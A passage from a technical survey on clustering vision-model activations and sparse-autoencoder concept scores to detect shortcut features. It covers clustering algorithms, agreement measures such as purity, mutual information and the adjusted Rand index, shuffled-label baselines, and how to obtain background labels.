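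Researchers may also divide each concept's scores by their standard deviation, so that concepts with large scores do not dominate. This gives rare concepts much more weight. If a concept scores 1 where it is present and 0 elsewhere, the 1 becomes 2 when half the images have the concept, and about 32 when one image in a thousand has it. This could help reveal a rare shortcut feature, such as the metal token on the X-rays, but it equally magnifies a concept whose scores are high on a few images by error.

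Concepts that occur together also distort the distance between images. If three concepts in the dictionary all respond to water, the squared distance counts water three times. This may not prevent useful grouping in practice. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) compared several types of SAE on DINOv2 activations for ten ImageNet classes. Concepts still occurred together, but cosine similarity between the scores separated the classes with every type of SAE.

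A poor choice of distance can produce visibly wrong groups. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) clusters the patches of a single image. When the distance was based only on attention, which measures how strongly the transformer links two patches, some groups included stray patches that were far from the rest and showed something else. The paper therefore also uses the distance between patches in the image.

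High-dimensional lists often cluster better after a further step that reduces the number of dimensions. *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders* (Lowe, Haurum and colleagues, 2024) tested clustering on 26 image datasets, using networks trained only on ImageNet. Most algorithms did best after UMAP, which maps points into fewer dimensions while keeping near neighbours close. Anything from 5 to 200 dimensions worked about equally well. But UMAP does not preserve distances, so the gap between two clusters on a UMAP plot does not show how different they are. Its dimensions don't stand for concepts either, so the researcher has to return to the original scores to see what the images in a cluster have in common.

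Lowe and colleagues, Nguyen and Kornblith, and Sohoni and colleagues all clustered activations. Their findings may not carry over exactly to concept scores from an SAE, because those scores are mostly zeros.

### Three algorithms

K-means divides the images into $k$ clusters $C_1,\dots,C_k$ so as to make the squared distances to the cluster centres as small as possible. With $f_i$ for the scores of image $i$, its objective is

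$$\min_{C_1,\dots,C_k}\ \sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{i\in C_j}\lVert f_i-\mu_j\rVert^2,\qquad \mu_j=\frac{1}{|C_j|}\sum_{i\in C_j}f_i.$$

K-means starts from $k$ initial centres, usually chosen at random. It assigns each image to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. The result may not be the best possible division, and different starting centres can lead to different clusters. K-means suits round clusters of similar size and spread. If the images run gradually from all grass to all water, it still divides them into separate clusters, even though there is no natural break.

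Agglomerative clustering starts with every image in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. The rule for measuring closeness between clusters is the linkage. Single linkage uses the closest pair of images, one from each cluster. It can follow a cluster of any shape, but a few intermediate images can chain two distinct groups together. Complete linkage uses the farthest pair, which favours compact clusters, and average linkage uses the mean over all pairs. Ward linkage merges the two clusters that add least to the k-means objective. For clusters with $n_1$ and $n_2$ images, the increase is

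$$\frac{n_1n_2}{n_1+n_2}\,\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2,$$

so Ward linkage shares the k-means preference for round clusters of similar size.

The merges form a tree, which is useful for studying higher-level structure. Cow pictures and tractor pictures might merge early into a farm branch, and that branch might join the city pictures only near the top. The algorithm gives the same result every time, but it cannot undo a bad early merge. It also compares every pair of images. The Waterbirds training set has 11.5 million pairs, which is manageable, but ImageNet's 1.2 million training images form about 720 billion pairs.

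HDBSCAN treats a cluster as a dense region surrounded by sparser ones. For each image $a$, it finds the distance to the $m$-th nearest neighbour, $\text{core}(a)$, which is large when the image is isolated. It then replaces the distance $d(a,b)$ between two images with

$$\max\{\text{core}(a),\ \text{core}(b),\ d(a,b)\}.$$

HDBSCAN first increases the distance between isolated images and all the others. It then builds a tree by single linkage, ignores branches below a minimum size and keeps the clusters that persist over the widest range of densities. It labels the remaining images as noise. Clusters can have any shape, and the researcher chooses a minimum cluster size instead of the number of clusters.

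Nguyen and Kornblith compared k-means with the four linkages on VGG-16, an older image network. They used three subsets of ImageNet, each with broad classes made up of four narrower ones, and tried to recover the narrow classes by clustering within each broad class. The table gives the share of images that belong to the most common narrow class in their cluster. Putting a whole broad class into one cluster would score 0.25.

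| Algorithm | Mixed objects | Living things | Non-living things |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.368 | 0.360 | 0.371 |
| Agglomerative, Ward | 0.368 | 0.364 | 0.377 |
| Agglomerative, complete | 0.337 | 0.340 | 0.344 |
| Agglomerative, average | 0.324 | 0.324 | 0.303 |
| Agglomerative, single | 0.268 | 0.269 | 0.266 |

K-means and Ward linkage performed almost equally, as their shared objective would suggest, and single linkage did barely better than putting everything in one cluster. Lowe and colleagues found that agglomerative clustering with a known number of clusters matched the labels best across 26 datasets. Its lead over k-means and spectral clustering, which works from a graph of similarities, was statistically significant but small. Prasse and colleagues also found little difference between k-means and agglomerative clustering, though they measured it indirectly, by the accuracy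 of classifiers built on the clusters.

HDBSCAN came last in the comparison by Lowe and colleagues and often labeled half the images as noise. The scoring penalized it by treating the noise as one more cluster, but Prasse and colleagues found that HDBSCAN also needed a lot of tuning before it gave meaningful clusters. Discarding so many images is risky in a search for shortcuts, because the exceptions that expose a shortcut, such as waterbirds on land, are few and may be scattered.

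### How many clusters

A common guide to the number of clusters is the silhouette score. For image $i$, let $a_i$ be the average distance to the other images in its cluster and $b_i$ the average distance to the images in the nearest other cluster. Its silhouette is

$$s_i=\frac{b_i-a_i}{\max(a_i,b_i)},$$

and the score of the whole clustering is the average over all images. A value near 1 means that the clusters are tight and far apart, and a value near 0 means that they overlap. An image with a negative value is closer on average to another cluster than to its own. The researcher tries several values of $k$ and keeps the one with the highest score, which is also the default in the tool of Huang and colleagues.

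The silhouette score can be computed without labels, but Lowe and colleagues found that it correlated with agreement between clusters and labels, particularly when they computed it after UMAP. A high score shows that the clusters are well separated, but does not show which features they are based on. In a dataset of house numbers, Lowe and colleagues noticed that the clusters followed the digits' colour and font more than their value. Clusters based on the background could also have a high silhouette score.

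Both k-means and the silhouette score handle small groups poorly. Suppose k-means has put all 1,113 waterbirds of the training set into one cluster and all 3,498 landbirds on land into another, and the researcher allows one more cluster. The formula for Ward linkage gives the amount by which a split lowers the objective, because merging the two parts would raise it by the same amount. Separating the 56 waterbirds on land from the other waterbirds lowers the objective by about 53 times the squared distance between the two centres. Cutting the landbirds on land into equal halves lowers it by about 875 times the squared distance between the centres of the halves. Halving the landbirds therefore lowers the objective more, even if the halves are only a quarter as far apart as the two groups of waterbirds. The landbirds could plausibly divide this way, because some of the forests behind them are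 bamboo and others broadleaf.

With too few clusters, the 56 birds are grouped either with the other waterbirds or with the landbirds on land, where they make up 1.6% of the cluster. Failing to separate them would barely lower the average silhouette score, since even raising the silhouettes of all 56 birds from 0 to 1 would add only 0.012.

Sohoni and colleagues found that k-means often missed small groups even when these were well separated, as did Gaussian mixtures, which allow stretched clusters. To fix this, they chose $k$ by the silhouette score, clustered again with a larger $k$, and kept the extra small clusters only if they passed another test based on silhouettes. Without such a filter, a large $k$ produces spurious clusters, some of which will look meaningful by chance.

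### Stability

A cluster that appears in only one run may be an accident of that run. The researcher can repeat k-means from different random starting centres, or cluster random subsamples of the images, and compare the results using the adjusted Rand index. For two clusterings of the same images, the index counts the pairs of images that both put together or both keep apart, then corrects the count for chance. Identical clusterings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0. Agglomerative clustering does not depend on random starting centres, but its clusters can still change when some of the images change.

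The index describes the clustering as a whole, and large clusters contribute most of the pairs, so a small mixed cluster needs its own check. For each subsample, the researcher can find the cluster that overlaps most with the original one and compute the Jaccard index of the two, counting only images in the subsample. If the Jaccard index is usually low, the mixed cluster is too unstable to be worth explaining.

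The measure of agreement also has to account for the number of clusters, $k$. Prasse and colleagues clustered image regions using different versions of CLIP and found that the clusterings agreed more as $k$ rose from 128 to 2,048, which they took as a sign that more clusters capture more meaningful distinctions. But they used normalised mutual information, which does not correct for chance. Lowe and colleagues point out that adding clusters can by itself raise this measure, so at least part of the increase may be an artefact.

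### How training affects the clusters

Nguyen and Kornblith also asked what determines whether a network's activations form clusters. They trained networks using only broad class labels, such as "bird" or "furniture", and then used Ward linkage to cluster new images within each broad class. They varied the number of clusters from 4 to 40 and measured how well the clusters matched the narrow classes, whose labels the networks had never received.

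With natural broad classes, the match was poor. The researchers then shuffled the mixed-objects dataset by randomly assigning four narrow classes to each broad one, so a broad class might combine a bird with a piece of furniture. In both ResNet-50 and VGG-16, the narrow classes within each broad class then separated much more clearly, especially in the later layers. This may be because unrelated classes share few visual features, so the simplest way to learn their common label is to learn separate features for each. Related classes can share features, which makes it less necessary for the network to distinguish them.

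Lowe and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks that had not been trained on such broad labels. On a large collection of plant and animal photographs, the clusters reflected coarse ranks such as kingdom and phylum well, but accounted for at most 10% of the information in the species labels. We should therefore expect clusters that mix closely related classes. Such clusters may show only that the model separates those classes badly, not that it represents the category they belong to.

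The quality of the clusters also depends on the layer. In Nguyen and Kornblith's tests, a linear classifier trained on the activations recovered the narrow classes better with almost every successive layer, but cluster quality fluctuated and, in VGG-16, peaked before the last layers. A classifier can therefore recover information from a layer even when the images do not cluster by it, so the absence of a water cluster does not prove that the model fails to encode water.

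Nguyen and Kornblith also report that a vision transformer produced worse clusters than ResNets with similar performance, but in their own results the transformer was less accurate than ResNet-50. It classified 81.3% of images correctly on the natural version of the dataset, compared with 92.2% for ResNet-50, and 72.6% on the shuffled version, compared with 88.3%. The transformer may have produced worse clusters simply because it had learned the task less well.

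Later results suggest that the training method matters as much as the architecture. Lowe and colleagues clustered the ImageNet-9 variants with both kinds of network. The networks had been trained on ImageNet, either with labels or with MoCo-v3 or DINO, which don't use labels. The table shows how well the clusters matched the nine classes, corrected for chance, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Training | Network | Original | Mixed-same | Mixed-rand |
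|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | ResNet-50 | 69 | 71 | 60 |
| With labels | Transformer | 61 | 66 | 51 |
| MoCo-v3 | ResNet-50 | 70 | 60 | 48 |
| MoCo-v3 | Transformer | 62 | 65 | 44 |
| DINO | ResNet-50 | 70 | 59 | 43 |
| DINO | Transformer | 72 | 73 | 61 |

On the original images, ResNet-50 did better than the transformer when trained with labels or MoCo-v3, but slightly worse when trained with DINO. Lowe and colleagues make no general claim about architecture, because the two networks differ in capacity. The clusters also depended on the background. The background gap (Mixed-same minus Mixed-rand) ranged from 11 to 21 points. It was 12 points for the DINO transformer, which Lowe and colleagues tentatively attribute to its attention focusing on the main object.

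Nguyen and Kornblith's most troublesome result for the test came from training the same network three times on the same data. The clusters matched the narrow classes about equally well each time, but the adjusted Rand index between runs was low in most layers, so the networks had grouped different images together. Ward linkage involves no randomness, so the clustering algorithm did not cause the differences. Only the last few layers of networks trained on the shuffled classes gave fairly consistent clusters, perhaps because the groups there were distinct enough to leave little room for variation. Lowe and colleagues used a single published version of each network, so their study does not test whether clusters vary between runs.

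Particular groups can still reappear across training runs when the clustering as a whole does not. Sohoni and colleagues recovered the waterbirds on land in all of their training runs, though at the modest precision described above, and a rare handwritten digit in 80% of runs. A mixed cluster from one network is evidence only about that network. Showing that the dataset leads models to group images by background requires finding the same cluster again after retraining.

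## Comparing the clusters with class and background labels

A clustering algorithm assigns each image an arbitrary cluster number. To see how the clusters relate to class and background, the researcher makes a table for each, counting the images with each label in each cluster. The usual measures of agreement each reduce a table to one number, and each loses information that matters in a search for shortcuts.

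To illustrate the losses, suppose an algorithm sorts 400 bird pictures, 100 from each of the four groups in Waterbirds, into two clusters.

| Group | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 90 | 10 |
| Landbirds on water | 20 | 80 |
| Waterbirds on land | 80 | 20 |
| Waterbirds on water | 10 | 90 |

The rows add up to 110 landbirds and 90 waterbirds in cluster 1, and 90 landbirds and 110 waterbirds in cluster 2. By background, cluster 1 has 170 pictures with land backgrounds and 30 with water, and cluster 2 has 30 with land and 170 with water. The clusters clearly follow the background. Class also makes a small difference, since landbirds on either background are ten percentage points more likely than waterbirds to be in cluster 1.

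### Purity

Purity is the share of images that have the most common label in their cluster. With $n_{cl}$ for the number of images in cluster $c$ with label $l$, and $n$ for the total,

$$\text{purity}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_c \max_l n_{cl}.$$

In the example, purity is (110 + 110)/400 = 55% for class and (170 + 170)/400 = 85% for background.

A single cluster with all 400 pictures would score 50% for either label, so the baseline for these percentages is well above zero. In the Waterbirds training set, a single cluster would score 76.8% for class, because 76.8% of the images are landbirds.

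Purity also rises with the number of clusters. If the researcher sorted the 400 pictures into 200 random pairs, about half the pairs would have matching backgrounds and score 100%. The others would score 50%, so overall purity would be about 75%. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of clustering* points out that purity is always 100% when each picture has its own cluster.

High purity obtained with many clusters therefore needs something to compare it with. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) clustered CLIP activations within each class and measured how pure the clusters were in the spurious attribute. Besides Waterbirds, it used CelebA, where the class is blond or non-blond hair and the spurious attribute is gender, and MetaShift, which shows cats and dogs with different objects around them. The last column of the table is calculated from the group sizes listed in the paper.

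| Dataset | Images | Clusters | Reported purity | Purity with one cluster per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 5,994 | 180 | 93.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 182,637 | 1,089 | 98.2% | 58.0% |
| MetaShift | 1,105 | 113 | 72.5% | 63.2% |

Clustering added 40 points on CelebA but fewer than 8 on Waterbirds, although the reported figures for the two datasets look similar. The MetaShift result is weaker still, because its clusters have about ten images each and random clusters that small would already score somewhat above 63.2%.

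Purity can also miss a real association between cluster and background. Suppose two clusters have 100 pictures each. The first has 60 land backgrounds and 40 water backgrounds, and the second has 95 land and 5 water. Water is eight times as common in the first cluster as in the second, but purity is 77.5%, the same as if the clusters were merged, because land is the most common background in both.

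### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much uncertainty about an image's label disappears once its cluster is known. The uncertainty before that is the entropy of the labels,

$$H(L)=-\sum_l p(l)\log_2 p(l),$$

where $p(l)$ is the share of images with label $l$. Two equally common labels have an entropy of 1 bit. With $p(c,l)$ for the share of images that are in cluster $c$ and have label $l$, the mutual information is

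$$I(C;L)=\sum_{c,l}p(c,l)\log_2\frac{p(c,l)}{p(c)\,p(l)}.$$

In the example, the background and class labels each have an entropy of 1 bit before the cluster is known. Within either cluster, the backgrounds split 85 to 15, which has an entropy of 0.610 bits, so the mutual information between cluster and background is 0.390 bits. The classes split 55 to 45, which has an entropy of 0.993 bits, so the mutual information between cluster and class is 0.007 bits.

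Unlike purity, mutual information detects the difference between the clusters with 60 and 95 land backgrounds (0.14 bits). But it too reaches its maximum when every image has its own cluster. Normalised mutual information (NMI) tries to correct this by dividing by the average of two entropies:

$$\text{NMI}=\frac{I(C;L)}{\tfrac12\,[H(C)+H(L)]}.$$

The entropy of the clusters, $H(C)$, grows with their number, so many small clusters lower the score, but this correction is only partial. *How to evaluate clustering with ground truth?* (Fränti, 2026) describes a clustering of artificial data with 100 true clusters, where the algorithm put 18 of its cluster centres in the wrong place and NMI was still 0.96.

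Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, object that the divisor depends on the clustering being evaluated. They recommend dividing by the entropy of the true labels alone, which gives the share of uncertainty about the label that the clusters remove. This suits a search for shortcuts because a researcher usually has many more clusters than kinds of background, and having several different water clusters is not a problem.

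Dividing by $H(L)$ also puts class and background on the same scale. In the Waterbirds test set, landbirds outnumber waterbirds, so class has an entropy of 0.76 bits, while background, which is evenly split, has 1 bit. Without the division, clusters that matched the background perfectly would score higher than clusters that matched the class perfectly.

### The adjusted Rand index

The adjusted Rand index can compare clusters with labels as well as with other clusterings. Let $N$ be the number of all pairs of images, $P$ the pairs that share a cluster, $Q$ the pairs that share a label, and $T$ the pairs that share both. If clusters and labels were unrelated, $T$ would be $PQ/N$ on average. The index is

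$$\text{ARI}=\frac{T-PQ/N}{\tfrac12(P+Q)-PQ/N}.$$

The two invented clusters score 0.008 for class and 0.489 for background.

Warrens and van der Hoef (2019), in *Understanding partition comparison indices based on counting object pairs*, explain why large clusters dominate the index. It combines scores for individual clusters and individual labels, each weighted by its number of pairs, which grows with the square of its size. A cluster of the 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set would contain 1,540 pairs, and a cluster of the 3,498 landbirds on land about 6.1 million. The small cluster could be perfectly pure or completely mixed without visibly changing the index. For this reason, the researcher should also calculate a score for each cluster, such as the share of its pairs that have the same label:

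$$v_c=\frac{\sum_l n_{cl}(n_{cl}-1)}{n_c(n_c-1)},$$

where $n_c$ is the number of images in the cluster.

The index also penalises fine divisions. The next table scores the two invented clusters and two other ways of dividing the same 400 pictures against the background labels.

| Clusters | Purity | NMI | Adjusted Rand index | Share of label entropy removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two clusters above | 85% | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
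| 20 clusters of 20, each with one background | 100% | 0.38 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 400 clusters of one picture | 100% | 0.21 | 0 | 1 |

The 20 clusters follow the background without exception, but they score lower than the two impure clusters on both NMI and the adjusted Rand index. They get the maximum score on the other two measures, but so do the 400 single-member clusters, which don't group anything together.

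### A baseline from shuffled labels

Shuffling the labels separates the last two cases. The researcher keeps the clusters fixed, reassigns the labels to the images at random, recalculates the measure, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The cluster sizes and the number of images with each label stay the same, so the shuffled scores show what clusters of those sizes would score if they were unrelated to the labels.

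The average score is above zero even for unrelated labels. Mutual information cannot be negative, so, as Jerdee and colleagues explain, chance differences in a finite sample can only push it up. With $K$ clusters, $M$ labels and $n$ images, the shuffled average is roughly

$$\frac{(K-1)(M-1)}{2n\ln 2}\ \text{bits},$$

provided the cells of the table are not too small. This gives 0.002 bits for the two invented clusters and 0.034 for the 20 pure ones. With one picture per cluster, every shuffle gives exactly 1 bit. Subtracting the baseline leaves 0.39, 0.97 and 0 bits, which is the right order.

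Adjusted mutual information makes the same subtraction, then rescales so that a perfect match scores 1. Lowe and colleagues chose it over the adjusted Rand index because it handles classes of unequal size better, though they report that the choice did not affect their findings. Jerdee and colleagues prefer a different correction, which subtracts the information needed to describe the table.

About 6% of shuffles would reach the observed class score of 0.007 bits or more, so the overall agreement with class is hard to distinguish from chance. Practically no shuffle would reach the observed background score of 0.390 bits.

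### When class and background go together

The groups in the example so far are equal in size. Now suppose there are 190 images of landbirds on land, 10 of landbirds on water, 10 of waterbirds on land and 190 of waterbirds on water, so that 95% of each class appears on its usual background. Cluster 1 still receives 90%, 20%, 80% and 10% of these groups, in that order.

| Measure | Class, equal groups | Background, equal groups | Class, skewed groups | Background, skewed groups |
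|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 55% | 85% | 86.5% | 89.5% |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.007 | 0.390 | 0.429 | 0.515 |
| Adjusted Rand index | 0.008 | 0.489 | 0.532 | 0.623 |

Class purity has risen from 55% to 86.5%, so the same clusters now appear to follow class. Shuffling all the labels does not reveal the error, because the clusters really are related to class in these images, by way of the background.

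Where no set with equal groups exists for the comparison, the researcher can measure how much the clusters reveal about the background among images of the same class. This is the conditional mutual information of cluster $C$ and background $B$ given class $Y$:

$$I(C;B\mid Y)=\sum_y p(y)\,I(C;B\mid Y=y).$$

*Information-Theoretic Bias Reduction via Causal View of Spurious Correlation* (Seo, Lee and Han, 2022) uses this quantity to measure bias in a network's activations. It holds the class fixed because a model trained to recognise the class will have activations related to it. If class and background are correlated, those activations will also be related to the background, even if the model doesn't use the background.

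The calculation for the 200 landbirds in the skewed set goes as follows. Cluster 1 holds 173 of them, or 86.5%, so the uncertainty about a landbird's cluster is 0.571 bits. For the 190 on land, the split is 90 to 10, with an entropy of 0.469. For the 10 on water, it is 20 to 80, with an entropy of 0.722. The mutual information is the uncertainty that disappears once the background is known:

$$0.571-(0.95\times0.469+0.05\times0.722)=0.089.$$

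The example is symmetrical, so the waterbirds also give 0.089 bits, and so does the average over the two classes. Among images with the same background, the clusters give only 0.003 bits of information about class. Shuffling the class labels within each background would give about 0.004 bits on average. The clusters in the skewed set therefore show no detectable relation to class once the background is fixed, but they are still related to background when the class is fixed.

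With equal groups, the two figures are 0.397 and 0.014. The value for background is much smaller in the skewed set, mainly because the background hardly varies within a class, so there is little information about it to recover. Dividing each background value by the entropy of the background within each class (0.286 bits in the skewed set and 1 bit in the equal one) gives much closer results, 31% for the skewed set and 40% for the equal one.

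The skewed result is also fragile because it depends on very few exceptions. If two more of the ten landbirds on water had been in cluster 1, the figure for landbirds would have fallen from 0.089 to 0.049. No calculation can help when there are no exceptions. In the MetaShift training images, the cats appear with beds and sofas and the dogs with benches and bikes. Conditional mutual information can show whether the clusters separate beds from sofas among the cats, but not whether a cluster of dogs follows the animal or something the bench and bike pictures share, because no cat appears with a bench or a bike.

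*Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) also compares class labels with spurious-attribute labels. It estimates how much information a network's activations carry about each by training a simple classifier to predict it from the activations.

Neither approach measures what the predictions depend on. On CelebA, Seo and colleagues compared ordinary training with training that gives more weight to groups with high error. The second method raised worst-group accuracy from 53.2% to 77.6%, but the activations still carried nearly as much information about gender. The conditional mutual information between activations and gender was 0.409, compared with 0.435 after ordinary training.

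### Obtaining background labels

Even the background labels in Waterbirds are imperfect, because some of the scenes used as backgrounds already contained birds. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) describes rebuilding the dataset without those scenes. If a dataset has no background labels, the researcher has to create them and allow for the resulting errors.

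One way to get background labels is to remove the object from each image with a segmentation model, cluster what is left, and use the clusters as provisional labels. If the model misses a bird's wing or leg, however, that part stays in the image, and the labels will partly reflect the class.

An image can still contain information about an object after the object has been cut out exactly. Lowe and colleagues clustered two versions of ImageNet-9 without the objects and scored the clusters against the nine classes. One version replaced the object with black pixels, and the other filled the whole rectangle around it with background texture. For a ResNet-50 trained with labels, the score was 47 with black pixels and 26 with filled rectangles, compared with 69 for the original images. Much of the difference between the two versions probably comes from the black shape, which keeps the object's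 outline. But filling the rectangle also removes some of the real surroundings, such as the branch under a bird, so the lower score may understate how much information about the class the background contains.

Labelling by hand avoids these problems but limits the number of images. With 20 clusters, two backgrounds and only 100 labelled images, background labels unrelated to the clusters would still give an estimated mutual information of about 0.14 bits, compared with 0.014 bits for 1,000 images. Estimating mutual information within each class requires more images because it spreads them over twice as many cells. People also disagree about scenes such as a beach or a marsh, so two people should label some of the same images independently to measure how often they differ.

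A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, can label the background of every image as land or water. The main risk is that the bird influences the label. CLIP makes the opposite error, in which the surroundings influence the label for the object. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% on water. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that CLIP's accuracy on baby pacifiers fell by 69.1% when there was no baby in the picture.

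The average effect over many classes may be much smaller. *Black Sheep in the Herd* (2025) tests two methods that classify images by comparing them with written lists of attributes. Removing the attributes identified as spurious lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in both, from 63.23% to 62.49% and from 64.34% to 63.45%. None of these results measures errors in background labels, so a researcher who uses such a model should check a sample from every class by hand.

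Errors in the background labels can make a cluster based on background harder to recognise, and the kind of error matters as much as the number. In the invented example with equal groups, random mistakes in 10% of the background labels would lower the mutual information with background from 0.390 to 0.240 bits. Suppose instead that the model labels the background as "water" for half of the waterbirds on land, such as a duck in a forest. The mutual information with background among waterbirds would then fall from 0.397 to 0.124 bits.

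Using the same model for the clusters and the labels can produce the opposite error. If CLIP mistakes a misty field for a lake, the picture may end up in a water cluster and also receive the label "water", so the agreement will look better than it is. Using a different model for the labels reduces this risk.

### Inspecting the images

Background labels cover only the attributes that somebody thought to label. To find others, the researcher has to look at the images. If a feature appears in a share $q$ of a large cluster, the chance that $m$ random images all lack it is $(1-q)^m$. A 95% chance of seeing at least one example therefore requires 14 images for a feature in 20% of the cluster, 29 for one in 10%, and 59 for one in 5%. A grid of nine images is too small, since it would have a 15% chance of showing no waterbirds on land in the cluster from Sohoni and colleagues where they made up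 as little as 19%.

Estimating how common a feature is takes more images than noticing it. If about half the cluster has the feature, a random sample of 50 images gives the share to within 14 percentage points with 95% confidence, and a sample of 100 gives it to within 10. Fifty images per cluster is a reasonable start, with more from any cluster that looks suspicious. In a mixed cluster, it is better to sample each class separately. If 90% of a cluster are landbirds, 50 random images will include only about five waterbirds, too few to tell whether the two classes share a background.

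The sample should be random because the images closest to the cluster's centre are its most typical members and don't represent the whole cluster. In the invented cluster 1, 15% of the images have water backgrounds, but these may well lie far from the centre, so the 20 closest images could all show land. Taking the images with the highest score for one concept is worse, because the top images for "water" will probably show water even if the cluster formed around something else.

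A feature that is common in one cluster may be just as common in the others. If 80% of the images sampled from a cluster show grass, grass distinguishes that cluster only if it is clearly rarer in the others, so the researcher also needs random samples from those. Mixing the samples and hiding their cluster numbers keeps the labeler's expectations about each cluster from biasing the labels.

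## Clusters that join related classes

A cluster of ImageNet photographs that mixes terriers, spaniels and hounds is more likely to reflect higher-level structure if it meets three conditions. First, the classes are close together in a taxonomy, a tree that divides broad categories into narrower ones. Second, the images stay together when the researcher removes or replaces their backgrounds. Third, the concepts that distinguish the cluster are features of the animals, such as muzzles and floppy ears, rather than parts of their surroundings, such as lawns and sofas.

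The usual taxonomy for ImageNet is WordNet. A simple guide to how closely two classes are related is their lowest common ancestor, the narrowest category that contains both. For two kinds of terrier it is "terrier", for a terrier and a goldfish it is "vertebrate", and for a terrier and a teapot it is something as broad as "object".

A cluster of related classes is weak evidence by itself that a model has learned high-level structure, because related classes can also share backgrounds. Dogs make up 118 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so three classes picked at random would all be dogs only about 0.16% of the time. A cluster of terriers, spaniels and hounds is therefore very unlikely to arise by chance, but it could have formed around the lawns where people photograph all three.

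### The farm cluster

The farm cluster comes from an experiment in which Rao and colleagues tested whether related concepts occur together. Their SAE had learned 8,192 concepts from CLIP's activations on a separate collection of captioned images. They used it to compute concept scores for the images in Places365, then ran k-means on the scores. They identified each cluster's strongest concepts from its centroid (the average scores of its images). They then displayed randomly selected clusters, each with its top concepts and some randomly chosen images. In one cluster, both the concepts and the images were related to farming.

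Choosing the clusters and images at random guards against showing only the best examples. The SAE was not trained on Places365, so it could not have learned the grouping from that dataset. But the result is purely qualitative. Rao and colleagues give neither the number of clusters nor a score for how well the clusters match the class labels, so it is unclear how typical the farm cluster is.

Some mixing of classes was likely in any case. Places365 has 365 classes, so with fewer clusters than that, at least one cluster must contain more than one class. The classes are also hard to separate. A classifier that Rao and colleagues built on the same kind of concept scores was right for only 53.5% of the images. It classified one orchard as a cultivated field, and the picture does look more like a field. A cluster of orchards and fields may show only that the scores barely distinguish them.

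The concepts in a centroid can also mislead. When the classifier labelled a lagoon as a natural lake, the top concept was "canoeing", although the picture contained no canoe. Similarly, "plane" was among the top concepts for an indoor bus station labelled as an airport terminal. Rao and colleagues suggest that CLIP or their own model had learned which things usually occur together. A strong "tractor" concept in a farm cluster could therefore mean that the images contain tractors, or just the kind of field where tractors work.

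Even better measurements on Places365 could not separate higher-level structure from reliance on backgrounds, because scene classes are defined by their settings. A model that groups farm scenes by their fields is using the right evidence. Removing the fields removes most of what makes the scene a farm, so the second condition does not apply.

Objects are a better test, and Rao and colleagues also clustered ImageNet. They describe nine of the resulting clusters:

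- close-ups of eagles, knitted garments, and ships sailing in the ocean
- infant rabbits, infant dogs, and people on bikes
- sea animals underwater, dogs with a particular texture, and birds flying in the sky

Three of the nine descriptions include a setting. The birds in the sky share both a category and a blue background, and the display cannot show which of the two led the algorithm to group them. It would help to know which clusters contain aeroplanes in the sky and which contain birds on the ground.

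### Nine images for one concept

The more recent *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "concept clustering" in a different sense. It describes images using phrases such as "large wings". The method starts with CLIP's text vectors for several thousand phrases and adjusts them so that the resulting concept scores preserve CLIP's predictions. The paper then shows the nine highest-scoring images for a given phrase. "Large wings" returns birds, "large buildings" returns architecture, and "a red background" returns pictures with a lot of red.

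The method retrieves images and does not divide the dataset into groups. The images in each set share a concept because the researchers selected them for it, and they did not compare the sets with class labels. The examples also show that a consistent set of images cannot distinguish high-level structure from shortcut reliance, since "large wings" describes an object and "a red background" describes a setting, but both produce consistent sets.

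Ozdemir and colleagues take this consistency to confirm that each concept direction has a clear meaning and is not entangled with others, but nine images are weak evidence. In their ImageNet-100 analysis, the average concept contributed noticeably to the scores of 516 images, so the top nine are less than 2% of them. The concept directions also had an average cosine of 0.75 with each other, so images that score high for one concept will often score high for many others. "A checkered or solid red sauce" appears among the top ten concepts for the American goldfinch, the green violetear (a hummingbird) and the hooded merganser (a duck). A cluster of these three species might share that concept, but the concept would not explain anything about them.

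The language model GPT-3 had generated the phrases from the class names, so some agreement between concepts and classes was likely from the start. Rao and colleagues, by contrast, discovered their concepts without using class names.

### Hierarchy in a network's mistakes

Better evidence that vision models learn class hierarchies comes from studies that measured how well the models match those hierarchies. An early example is *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* by Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017). They examined the errors of publicly available ImageNet classifiers using a confusion matrix, which counts how often a network mistakes each class for every other class. They then reordered the matrix to put classes with similar patterns of confusion next to each other.

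Two large blocks emerged, one of natural objects such as plants and animals and the other of artefacts such as vehicles and devices. More than 98% of the errors stayed within a block. If the blocks were equal in size and errors fell at random, the figure would be about 50%. Each block contained smaller ones, and ordering the classes by WordNet revealed the same structure. The networks received no information about the hierarchy during training.

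The broad distinctions also appeared first in training. In AlexNet, an early image network, the two blocks were visible after one pass through the data, and subgroups emerged during the second. When Alsallakh and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations, early layers separated the broad groups almost as well as the output did, while narrower groups required later layers. Early layers detect fairly simple features, so the broadest distinctions may need little more than texture and colour, which backgrounds have as much as objects do.

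To find out what held the groups together, the researchers looked for neurons that responded to a whole group. For a neuron $N$ and a group of classes $G$, they calculated

$$R_G(N)=\frac{\text{lower quartile of the responses to images in } G}{\text{upper quartile of the responses to all other images}}.$$

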